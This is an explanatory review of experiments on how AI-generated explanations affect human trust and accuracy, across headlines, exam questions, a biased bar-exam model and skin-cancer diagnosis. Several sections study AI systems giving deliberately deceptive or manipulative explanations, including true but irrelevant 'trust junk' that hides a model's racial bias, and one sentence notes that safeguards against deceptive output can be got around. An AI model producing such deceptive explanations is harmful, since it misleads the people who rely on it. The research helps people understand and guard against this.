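Competent students who doubted themselves were the only group that did worse overall with explanations. Khanna and colleagues infer that persuasive text overrode justified scepticism. That may be so, but these students also started higher, so their score could fall further. Without explanations, they kept 22.4% on the correct drug when the AI was wrong, compared with 8.6% for the confident but less competent group. The analysis was exploratory, and the difference between more and less competent students when the AI was wrong was not statistically significant, so I would treat the result as a lead that needs testing.

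Showing probabilities did not protect students from misleading explanations. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy from 10.4% to 7.3% in the groups that saw a single recommendation (a difference that could be chance) and from 18.2% to 11.6% in the groups that saw probabilities. The drop was larger in points with probabilities (6.6 against 3.1). Khanna and colleagues suggest that "70% B, 30% A" leaves a reader in doubt, and that a persuasive explanation for B then removes that doubt. Relative to starting accuracy, though, the drops were similar, at roughly a third in each format. Among students who saw explanations, those who also saw probabilities still did better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its second choice was sometimes the correct drug.

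### Reasons with no content

Psychologists studied why people accept bad reasons long before LLMs existed. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) proposed that people often respond to the form of a reason and ignore its content. Experimenters approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. The experimenters either gave no reason, said they were in a rush, or said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copier. Langer and colleagues called the last kind of reason "placebic", after the placebo.

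| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small favour** | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| **Large favour** | 24% | 24% | 42% |

A favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person. The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones.

The study is famous, but its evidence is thin. Each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people. A statistical critique, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), gives a standard error of 14 points for the 33-point rise from 60% to 93%. The contrast between small and large favours is even less certain. The critique also describes copier experiments, published by Folkes in 1985, that did not reproduce the result. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because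 I feel really sick", so they were evidently paying attention to what the reason said.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad, and for lunch the app recommended a salad. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose it, compared with four of the ten who saw an empty explanation and four of the ten who saw a real one. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. The empty explanation also had some content, a promise that the recommendation would give "the best result" because the algorithm had calculated it. The four who chose the salad after reading it said they wanted the best result for the mother.

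A larger study found no such benefit from empty reasons. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should claim their state pension. After each practice case, some participants read a useful explanation, such as that a person with a long life ahead should claim later. Others read only that the correct age "produces the most benefits", and a third group read nothing. In the test that followed, the average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. The two groups that read explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, but they were no more satisfied with the practice than the group that read nothing. Because the explanations accompanied correct answers, the study can't show whether an empty reason makes people follow wrong advice.

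Some explanations reduce trust. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people in an image-labelling task underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. Unlike "because the algorithm calculated it", a visibly odd explanation gives the user something to object to. Personality may also matter. *The Drawback of Insight* (Pias, Akter and colleagues, 2024) found that people who were more neurotic and less comfortable with technology agreed more with recommendations that came without explanations.

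### Surface cues

Two-process theories of persuasion, the best known of which is Petty and Cacioppo's from 1986, are less sweeping. In these theories, people weigh a message's arguments if they are able and motivated to analyse it. Otherwise they judge it by surface cues, such as its length, its tone or how expert the source seems. Khanna and colleagues' model fits this account, with fluency as the cue.

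If surface cues drive belief, people should rely more on an AI whose explanations are worded more persuasively. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to use a short table of facts to judge whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. All four groups saw an LLM's prediction, and three also saw an explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style depending on the group. The explanations were similar in length.

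Neutral explanations made people follow the prediction significantly more often than the prediction alone. Persuasive explanations had a borderline effect, and with extreme ones the increase tapered off. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why overall accuracy didn't improve. The weaker effects of the persuasive and extreme explanations count against the simplest version of the cue account, but not decisively, because readers may have taken the exaggerated language in the extreme explanations as a cue for distrust, and the neutral ones were presumably fluent already.

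Stronger support comes from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), which asked 125 high-school graduates to judge an LLM's answers to science and mathematics problems too hard for them to check. Half the answers were wrong. One group also saw the model's step-by-step reasoning. When these participants found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. Feeling that they understood seems to have guided what they accepted without making them more accurate. The reverse is also possible, since someone who already believes an answer may find the reasoning behind it more helpful.

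People also rely on an adviser's track record, which is a more sensible cue but can mislead them when a usually reliable adviser is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared advice from LLMs with advice from people, and found that a record of helpful advice did more to make LLMs persuasive than it did for humans. Conversations with LLMs also persuaded people more than fixed hints did. In one exchange, an LLM that had been right four times in a row talked a participant out of a correct answer.

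### One answer becomes easier to imagine

A third account is that the content of an explanation persuades people. To follow an argument that a mole is a melanoma, a reader has to picture how it could be one. The reader doesn't do this for the harmless alternative, so melanoma comes to mind more easily and seems more likely. This can happen to careful readers too, and it suggests giving them an argument for the other answer as well.

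One comparison by Palod and colleagues is relevant to this account, though they did not set out to test it. Some participants saw an argument that the LLM's answer was correct, and others saw arguments for and against it.

| Answers that people accepted | Answer only | Argument for | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | 60.4% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| **AI is wrong** | 54.2% | 58.0% | 46.9% |

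The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. Each group had only 25 people, and each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so differences of seven points or less could easily be noise. Another possible explanation for the results is that the arguments against an answer contained useful information about its flaws.

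### Where the accounts conflict

The three accounts make different predictions about what would change people's minds.

| | Empty reason | More persuasive wording | Arguments on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People respond to the form of a reason** | Works as well as a real one | Makes no difference | No clear prediction |
| **People judge by surface cues** | Works if it looks like a reason | Increases belief | No clear prediction |
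| **One answer is easier to imagine** | Does little | Makes little difference | Reduce belief in the answer |
| **What experiments found** | Mixed results | No further increase in reliance | Fewer wrong answers accepted, in a small study |

The imagination account fits this table best but has the weakest evidence, and it does not easily explain the medical students' results. Students who first favoured the correct drug had already pictured the alternative, yet they still lost 14.4 points when given explanations for the wrong drug. The explanations that came with probabilities also discussed two drugs, and they did at least as much harm as the others. In the atorvastatin case, however, the text compared the two drugs and then recommended one, which is different from arguing against its own recommendation.

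One result fits none of the accounts well. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI worked. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. Participants tended to go with their own intuition, and perhaps giving people a reason about a pop song mainly prompts them to disagree with it.

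The accounts also differ on how high stakes should affect people. If people accept empty reasons because they aren't paying attention, a serious decision should make them more attentive, as the large favour seemed to at the copying machine. According to two-process theories, attention helps only people who can analyse the argument and think checking it is worth the effort. A patient who knows nothing about blood fats can read the case for atorvastatin three times and still be able to judge it only by its tone. If people are misled because they imagine only one answer, extra effort could even make the problem worse when all of it goes into understanding the reasons on the screen. The medical students knew some pharmacology, and both their own pay and a donation to patients depended on their accuracy, but the explanations still misled them.

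## Are deliberately deceptive explanations more convincing than honest ones?

Deliberately deceptive explanations change people's beliefs more than honest ones do, but people end up agreeing more with honest ones. The explanations for the wrong drugs are a different case, because nobody meant them to mislead the medical students.

### True and false headlines

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 Americans to judge 20 short statements each. About half judged news headlines, and the rest judged trivia, such as whether the Empire State Building has more than 70 lifts. Participants rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change their rating.

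People in the experiment were randomly assigned to see either a bare verdict ("This is FALSE") or a verdict with a reason. In both groups, about half of the feedback was deceptive, calling true statements false or false ones true. For example, one headline correctly reported that President Biden had visited American troops in Poland. The deceptive reason for calling it false was that he had only visited troops in Germany "who may be deployed to Poland".

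This table shows the average final rating of the headlines, calculated from the coefficients of the paper's regression.

| | Honest verdict | Honest verdict and reason | Deceptive verdict | Deceptive verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False headlines** | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| **True headlines** | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Adding a reason to a deceptive verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and lowered belief in true ones by the same amount. This small shift was enough to make false headlines more believable than true ones. People who saw only deceptive verdicts still found true headlines slightly more believable.

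About 70% of the harm would have happened if people had seen only the deceptive verdicts, without reasons. Among people who saw reasons, false headlines were rated 1.03 points higher when the feedback was deceptive than when it was honest. Among those who saw only verdicts, the difference was 0.71 points. Deceptive feedback lowered ratings of true headlines by 1.41 points with reasons and 1.01 without. Most of the medical students' losses likewise came from the wrong advice itself. Even with a deceptive reason, the average rating of a false headline stayed below 3, the middle of the scale.

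### Bigger changes, less agreement

The claim that deceptive AI is more convincing comes from a different comparison, in which Danry and colleagues measured how far each rating moved, in either direction, after people saw a verdict with a reason. For false headlines, ratings moved 0.39 points on average after honest explanations and 0.68 after deceptive ones. For true headlines, they moved 0.54 and 0.94. The published version of the study, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), suggests that deceptive explanations may benefit from novelty and emotional content, as false news seems to on social media.

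A simpler possibility is that deceptive explanations have more room to change people's beliefs because they contradict those beliefs more often. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who already rates a false headline 1.5 can move only half a point if the AI honestly calls it false, but 3.5 points if the AI calls it true.

In their final ratings, however, people agreed more with honest explanations. When the AI gave a reason for calling a headline false, people ended up 0.61 points from full agreement if the reason was honest and 1.36 points away if it was deceptive. When it called a headline true, the distances were 1.23 and 2.36. This is presumably because people often agreed with the honest explanations before reading them. A fairer test of persuasiveness would compare only people who started out equally far from the AI's verdict.

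The researchers classified half of the honest explanations (14 of 28) as not logically supporting their verdicts. In one, the reason given for Anthony Fauci not having won the Nobel Peace Prize was that Barack Obama had won it in 2009. The same proportion of deceptive explanations had this flaw, so the comparison is fair, but it is unclear how well a good honest explanation would have done.

### Does careful thinking protect people?

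Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict. For example, if Biden had never visited troops in Poland, a headline saying that he had would have to be false. One deceptive explanation supporting a headline that Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize was invalid because it said only that he had been honoured for HIV research, which doesn't establish that he won the prize.

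People believed false headlines less when the deceptive reason was invalid (an average rating of 2.35, compared with 2.58 when it was valid). For true headlines, validity made almost no difference (2.46 and 2.48). Danry and colleagues conclude that training in logic could help people resist deception, but the evidence for this is weak. The study used only 11 false headlines, and only four had a valid deceptive reason. One with an invalid reason claimed that Dick Cheney, a former vice-president, had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay, which many readers would reject whatever the argument. The paper describes an analysis of people who saw explanations, but its table includes all 11,780 headline ratings, even those from people who saw only verdicts. Some of the apparent effect of logic may therefore come from the headlines themselves.

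The study found no significant relationship between how reflective participants were and how much deceptive verdicts or reasons swayed them. It measured reflectiveness with a three-question version of the cognitive reflection test, which consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Three questions give only a rough measure, so the study could have missed a modest protective effect.

People who distrusted AI were less swayed by its deceptive verdicts, but adding a reason to the verdict swayed them about as much as it swayed people who trusted AI. After a deceptive verdict with no reason given, people rated false headlines about a third of a point higher for each standard deviation of extra trust. However, people filled out the trust questionnaire after the task, so being convinced by the AI may have made them trust it more.

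Danry and colleagues also suggest that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be more susceptible to deceptive explanations. Their coefficients suggest, more mildly, that these people lost most of a small advantage rather than became worse than everyone else. When the AI gave a deceptive verdict without reasons, participants rated false headlines 0.16 points lower for each additional standard deviation of self-rated knowledge. When it gave deceptive reasons too, the difference shrank to 0.05 points.

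### Trivia and the question of stakes

For trivia, a deceptive verdict alone raised the average rating of false statements from 2.29 to 3.48 and lowered that of true statements from 3.81 to 2.43. When the AI also gave reasons, the ratings were 3.47 and 2.25, and neither differed significantly from the rating with the verdict alone.

Danry and colleagues suggest that people may believe trivia more easily, without needing a reason, because less is at stake. That would be almost the opposite of the copying-machine experiment, in which an empty reason worked for small favours but not for large ones. But the headline experiment didn't vary the stakes. Participants received the same hourly pay for either kind of statement and lost nothing if they were wrong. Headlines may matter more to people, but participants also reported knowing more about them, rating their knowledge at 2.71 out of 5 for false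 headlines and 2.25 for false trivia. Someone who doesn't know how many points the letter K is worth in Scrabble has little reason to resist a verdict, with or without an argument.

### What newer models change

The researchers used GPT-3, now several generations old, to generate five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines. They filtered the explanations for relevance and repetition, checked them by hand, and kept one of each kind for 28 headlines. Participants therefore saw text closer to GPT-3's best output than to its average.

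Danry and colleagues expect newer models to write more persuasive deceptive explanations, and note that people can get around the safeguards meant to prevent this. Newer models should also make fewer of the logical slips that seemed to put readers off. That makes the experiment more likely to understate than to overstate what deceptive text can do today, although readers may also have become warier of AI since then. (A later section covers deceptive AI used with physicians.)

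### When wrong answers earn as much trust as right ones

Fan and colleagues, who proposed the trust miscalibration gap, used a newer model, Llama-3.3-70B. They showed 205 people 40 multiple-choice exam questions each, taken from a standard collection. Each question came with the AI's answer and an explanation, and 30 of the 40 answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and picked the main reason for their rating.

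| Main reason for the rating | Share of ratings, wrong answers | Share of ratings, right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The explanation** | 65.0% | 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| **Own knowledge** | 19.9% | 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| **General view of AI** | 14.4% | 10.6% | 4.03 | 3.98 |

People who judged by the explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that such people are easy to manipulate and can't detect errors. People who used their own knowledge distinguished much better between right and wrong answers because they trusted right answers much more than everyone else did. They trusted wrong answers about as much as the others.

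The near-tie applies only to one group, and people sorted themselves into that group after seeing the answer and explanation. Anyone who recognised an answer as right or wrong could say that they had relied on their own knowledge. The people left to judge by the explanation were probably those who couldn't tell, which would explain why they trusted right and wrong answers about equally. Across all ratings, trust was 0.37 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so people noticed some errors even though their trust was poorly calibrated.

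The study also cannot show that deceptive explanations caused the trust in wrong answers, because the answer and its explanation always changed together. People might also have rated the wrong answers 4.5 without any explanation. In the headline experiment, belief in false headlines was 1.03 points higher with deceptive explanations than with honest ones, but there was already a 0.71-point difference among people who saw only verdicts. Without that verdict-only group, Danry and colleagues might have credited the whole 1.03 points to the explanations.

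Their participants also rated each headline before seeing the feedback, so the researchers could measure how beliefs changed. Fan and colleagues collected only one rating per question, and their survey asked "how much you trust the AI-generated explanation", not whether the participant would accept the answer. Participants in that survey made no decision that could go wrong, so they risked nothing by giving high ratings.

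### Difficulty and field

The study by Fan and colleagues is more useful for showing where people fail to tell right answers from wrong ones. The clearest pattern involves the difficulty of the questions, which another LLM, GPT-4o, had scored.

| Difficulty | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| **Medium** | 4.88 | 4.79 |
| **High** | 4.53 | 4.73 |

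People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions, but slightly more on hard questions. Fan and colleagues attribute the result on hard questions to people losing confidence in their own judgment and deferring to the AI. That could explain why people would trust right and wrong answers equally, but not why they trusted wrong ones more. One possible reason is that a correct explanation of a hard question has to include the hard part, while an argument for a wrong answer can be kept simple.

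Results also varied by field.

| Field | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology, medicine and health** | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| **Business and management** | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| **Physical sciences and engineering** | 4.76 | 4.68 |
| **Mathematics and logic** | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| **Social sciences and law** | 5.04 | 3.92 |
| **Politics and history** | 5.00 | 3.71 |

In medicine and business, people trusted wrong answers more than right ones. Fan and colleagues describe these as fact-driven fields, where figures and references can make an explanation seem authoritative, and contrast them with fields that depend on logic or interpretation. But history is full of facts too, and wrong answers did worst there. The difficulty of the questions may account for the pattern better, because the three fields at the bottom of the table look much like the easy questions, with trust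 of about 5 for right answers and just under 4 for wrong ones. If the questions in those fields were easier, or more familiar to people without specialist training, the subject might matter little. Fan and colleagues analyse difficulty and field separately, so their results can't separate the two effects.

The pattern doesn't follow the usual stakes of each field either. Medical errors can kill, unlike most management errors, yet participants trusted wrong answers almost equally in both fields (5.10 and 5.07). Legal errors can also be grave, but trust in wrong answers was only 3.92 in law and social science. The participants were answering exam questions, such as what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing, not treating patients or running companies. The comparison gives some evidence of how people judge explanations on different subjects, but not of how they behave when the consequences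 differ.

### Styles that earned trust

Fan and colleagues varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of the explanations. In nearly every field, explanations that cited outside sources or statistics earned more trust than those that didn't. A neutral tone did better than flattery or sympathy in most fields. Examples, and lists of the factors behind an answer, helped in business, law, politics and mathematics, while visual formatting mattered mainly in mathematics. Broadly, the most trusted wrong answers came with explanations that read as if an expert had written them.

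This fits the finding by Marusich and colleagues that making an already fluent explanation more forceful did not increase reliance further. It also makes deception harder to spot, since careful readers would hope to find calm prose with references, and the references protect them only if they look them up.

The paper also ranks combinations of styles. With the top-ranked ones, people trusted wrong answers up to 0.91 points more than right ones. These rankings deserve less weight, because each combination had only roughly 45 ratings of wrong answers (about 5,660 ratings across 126 combinations) and some probably ranked high by luck.

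Some groups were better than others at telling right answers from wrong. Participants aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than right ones, while in every older group the gap was about half a point or more. The gap was 0.56 points for people with a bachelor's degree and 0.19 for those with some college education. People who strongly trusted AI before the study rated wrong answers at 4.61 and right ones at 5.78. Fan and colleagues call this group especially vulnerable because its trust stayed high for wrong answers. However, these people told right answers from wrong better than the average participant, so their initial trust mostly raised their ratings of right answers.

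### Repeated exposure

Fan and colleagues found little sign that people learned from one question to the next to distrust an AI that kept deceiving them. Whether the previous answer had been right or wrong made no measurable difference to trust in the current one. Trust fell slowly over the whole session, by about 0.005 points per question.

Fan and colleagues report a much steeper fall in trust after what they call detected attacks, meaning wrong answers that a participant had rated 3 or lower. Average trust in the next answer was 4.1 after one detected attack and close to 2 after ten in a row. They read this as erosion of trust, but someone who gives ten low ratings in a row is probably a sceptic who would have rated the next answer low anyway. The reverse pattern, in which trust rose above 5.8 after ten right answers that people had rated highly, has the same problem.

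Most participants' general trust in AI was the same after the study as before it, even though they saw wrong answers to 30 of the 40 questions. 10.1% of participants moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and 10.9% moved the other way.

### Misleading people with true statements

An explanation can be deceptive even if everything in it is true. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested whether true but irrelevant detail could make a plainly biased model look acceptable. They use "trust junk", a term from earlier work, to mean material that makes a system seem trustworthy without helping anyone judge it.

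Their model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer in the United States. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, it was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

Eighty-three people recruited online each judged eight candidates with the model's help. The experiment randomly assigned them to one of three displays:

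- The basic display showed the candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed it.
- The medium display added statistics on the model's accuracy.
- The full display also added charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's, and short profiles of three similar candidates with their real exam results.

All the information was accurate, but the researchers chose it to hide the bias. The charts covered grades and other facts that the model ignored. The researchers presented similar candidates with their real results instead of the model's predictions, because the predictions would have revealed that the model expected every Black man to fail.

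The extra detail in the full display affected both what people chose and how much they said they trusted the model. People who saw it agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. Of their mistakes, 89.3% came from following the model, compared with 75.3% for the other groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for people who saw the basic display. The average for the medium display was 20.1, which did not differ significantly from either.

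The effect on perceived fairness was less consistent. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who saw the basic display rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9, while both groups that saw more detail rated it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people who saw the basic display raised a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups.

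Concerns about bias seem to matter a good deal for trust. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), how biased people thought a model was predicted their trust in it, and how well they understood its charts did not add significantly to that prediction. They also trusted a model more if they expected it to grant them a loan. Detail that stops people from suspecting bias could therefore raise trust even if they fully understand it. The law students studied by Lakkaraju and Bastani likewise accepted a biased bail model when its explanation did not mention race or gender.

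The experiment by Correll and colleagues can't separate the effect of the amount of information from the effect of its content. The full display contained more information, but it also included material that suggested a wrong account of how the model worked. Testing an equally detailed display that exposed the bias would separate the two effects. The groups were also small, with 27 or 28 people each.

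Only three of the 83 participants showed a partial understanding of what drove the predictions, and none described it fully, although a complete and honest explanation would have taken one sentence.

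## What do mistaken explanations do to medical diagnosis?

Most misleading explanations in medicine are probably mistakes rather than deceptions. The largest recent study of how people respond to them is *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which included the mole labelled as a melanoma. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026, eight months after the preprint.

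The study consists of two experiments. In the first, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless. In the second, 153 primary care physicians each looked at 12 photographs of various skin diseases and typed in the three most likely diagnoses for each photograph. Another 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians. Everyone judged each photograph once with the AI's help and once without. The AI always gave a diagnosis and its level of confidence. Some participants saw only this, and others also saw a heat map, a set of similar pictures, or text from an LLM, depending on their group.

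### Lay people judging moles

The lay participants classified 69.7% of the moles correctly on their own and 75.8% with the AI. The AI was right about 10 of each person's 12 photographs, and its effect on those was very different from its effect on the 2 it got wrong.

| Change in lay accuracy (points) | AI is right | AI is wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis only** | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
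| **Heat map** | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| **Similar pictures** | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| **LLM text** | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures come from the preprint by Xu and colleagues. The published version appears to agree, since Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports Xu's results for LLM text as a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%.

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, and in every row the loss is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain. The explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more without making them better at telling when to follow it. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe that a wrong model hurt people more than a right one helped them, and that they benefited overall only because the model was very good. If people had responded the same way to a less accurate AI, they would have done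 worse than with no AI once its accuracy fell below about 61% to 63%, whichever format it used.

Most of the damage came from the advice itself, as it did with the false headlines. People lost 14.6 points when they saw a wrong diagnosis without any explanation, about 70% of what they lost when it came with LLM text. In Xu and colleagues' statistical model, the text added an estimated 4.8 points to the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. The text very likely made things worse, but the extra harm could have been small or large.

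For moles, overall accuracy also doesn't show that the AI mainly reduced false alarms. It improved accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points. Since half of the photographs showed melanomas, the overall gain implies an improvement of only about one point on those. Compared with the diagnosis alone, the LLM text raised accuracy by 4.8 points on the ten photographs the AI diagnosed correctly and lowered it by 6.5 points on the two it got wrong. The text therefore did net harm if following a wrong diagnosis was more than about 3.7 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That seems likely for missed melanomas, but the losses also include false alarms, so the actual balance is unknown.

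Three dermatologists rated how correct the explanations were and how well they would support a diagnosis. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people who read LLM text were 11.7 points more accurate than those who saw heat maps and 9.2 points more than those who saw similar pictures. Poor text still persuaded them, which helped only because the AI was right. Zewe reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, and that LLM text made them more confident in their wrong answers.

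Xu and colleagues suggest that text is persuasive because it takes little effort to use. Readers have to interpret a heat map or compare a set of pictures, but a paragraph gives them an explanation already worked out. A phrase like "irregular border" can also change how they see the mole. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure effort, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its tone more confident. Text from another model, or from GPT-4V with a more cautious prompt, might have persuaded fewer people.

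An AI's explanation can help people even when its answer is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) studied lay people reading radiology reports. In some tasks where both the person and the AI were wrong, seeing the AI's explanation led people to the right answer. The paper suggests that the explanations made people reflect on their own decisions. A weak reason can make readers doubt a conclusion, even one they had already reached on their own.

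People who ask a general chatbot about a mole may get wrong advice more often than these participants did. Lynch (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two of the most capable models available that October, on 200 biopsied lesions in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*. The models had to choose among six diagnoses and were right for 84 and 85 of the lesions, about 42% each. Both called an invasive melanoma on an ear a harmless warty growth and said that the patient could be discharged. The lesions were harder than average, because each had worried a clinician enough to remove it, and choosing among six diagnoses is harder than choosing between two. Lynch tested only the models and did not measure how many people would believe their wrong advice.

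### Physicians with little accuracy to lose

The physicians seemed much harder to mislead. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with it. LLM text also helped them no more than a diagnosis alone. The AI raised the accuracy of their first choice by 25.8 points when it gave only a diagnosis and by 17.7 points when it added text, a difference that could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. Xu told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the same explanation to form an opinion.

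The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the physicians' accuracy was already too low to fall much. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. They had to choose from 445 diseases using a single photograph and no patient history. The lay people chose between two labels and started near 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician replaces one wrong diagnosis with another that the AI suggested, even though the AI has clearly misled that physician.

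The physicians also made limited use of the AI's correct answers. The AI was right in about 80% of cases, but after seeing its answers, the physicians ranked the right diagnosis first only about 33% of the time and in their top three about 60% of the time. Many of them apparently treated the AI's answer as one possibility among several, which limits the harm from wrong answers but also reduces the benefit of right ones.

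Comparing the physicians with the medical students is more informative, because both groups did the same task. The students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who gave correct answers only when the AI was correct. In their statistical model, the proportion of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). Experience with skin disease had a separate effect of about the same size.

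This measure of deference is flawed because it also counts people who ignore the AI and judge badly. Someone who ignores the AI and classifies 60% of moles correctly has a 16% chance of misjudging both photographs that the AI gets wrong, and so being counted as deferential. For someone who is right 80% of the time, the chance is 4%. Among lay people, the deferential participants had been less accurate without the AI (65.8%, against 72.5% for the rest), and Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but part of the link arises because less accurate people are more likely to be counted as deferential even when they ignore the AI.

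One advantage of LLM text was that physicians' confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without the AI. This held even when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues think this happened because the physicians were wary of LLMs and so thought harder about these cases.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

In both experiments, half of the participants judged each photograph before seeing the AI's answer. The other half saw the AI's answer first, then reconsidered the case with the answer hidden. The order made no difference to final accuracy among lay people or physicians, but Xu and colleagues report that people who saw the AI's answer first deferred to it more. Among lay people, the share who were deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, for those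 who read LLM text.

The study is too small to establish the size of the increase among physicians. It divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of format and order, with about 19 in each, so a rise of 19 points represents three or four people. The increases among lay people were not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. The direction of the effect is plausible, and Columbia DBMI presents it as a vulnerability among physicians. The increase would matter a great deal if it were reliable, because it suggests that expertise protects doctors only if they consider the case before seeing the AI's output.

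Early advice has benefits too. In a separate study of radiologists, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Advice that comes first may simply have more influence, whether it is right or wrong.

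### Radiologists who read the reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues also provide the best evidence that explanations can help experts. They asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 real cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and at least one scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis, for a total of 2,020 assessments. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

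- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a brief justification
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis

The researchers left GPT-4's errors in place.

| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain in accuracy over no AI (points)** | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Right diagnoses followed, sound explanation** | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
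| **Wrong diagnoses followed, mistaken explanation** | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| **AI's own accuracy** | 75% | 65% | 80% |

Only the step-by-step reasoning produced a significant gain over working alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 19.2 points. It also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians judge whether to trust a diagnosis. By contrast, the medical students who chose drugs lost accuracy when fluent text supported a wrong answer.

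The rates at which radiologists followed wrong diagnoses support only part of that conclusion. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed far fewer wrong diagnoses than those who saw a list, but about as many as those who saw a single diagnosis with hardly any explanation (30.4% and 30.6%). The reasoning didn't make them rely too much on the AI, but it didn't help them catch more errors than almost no explanation did.

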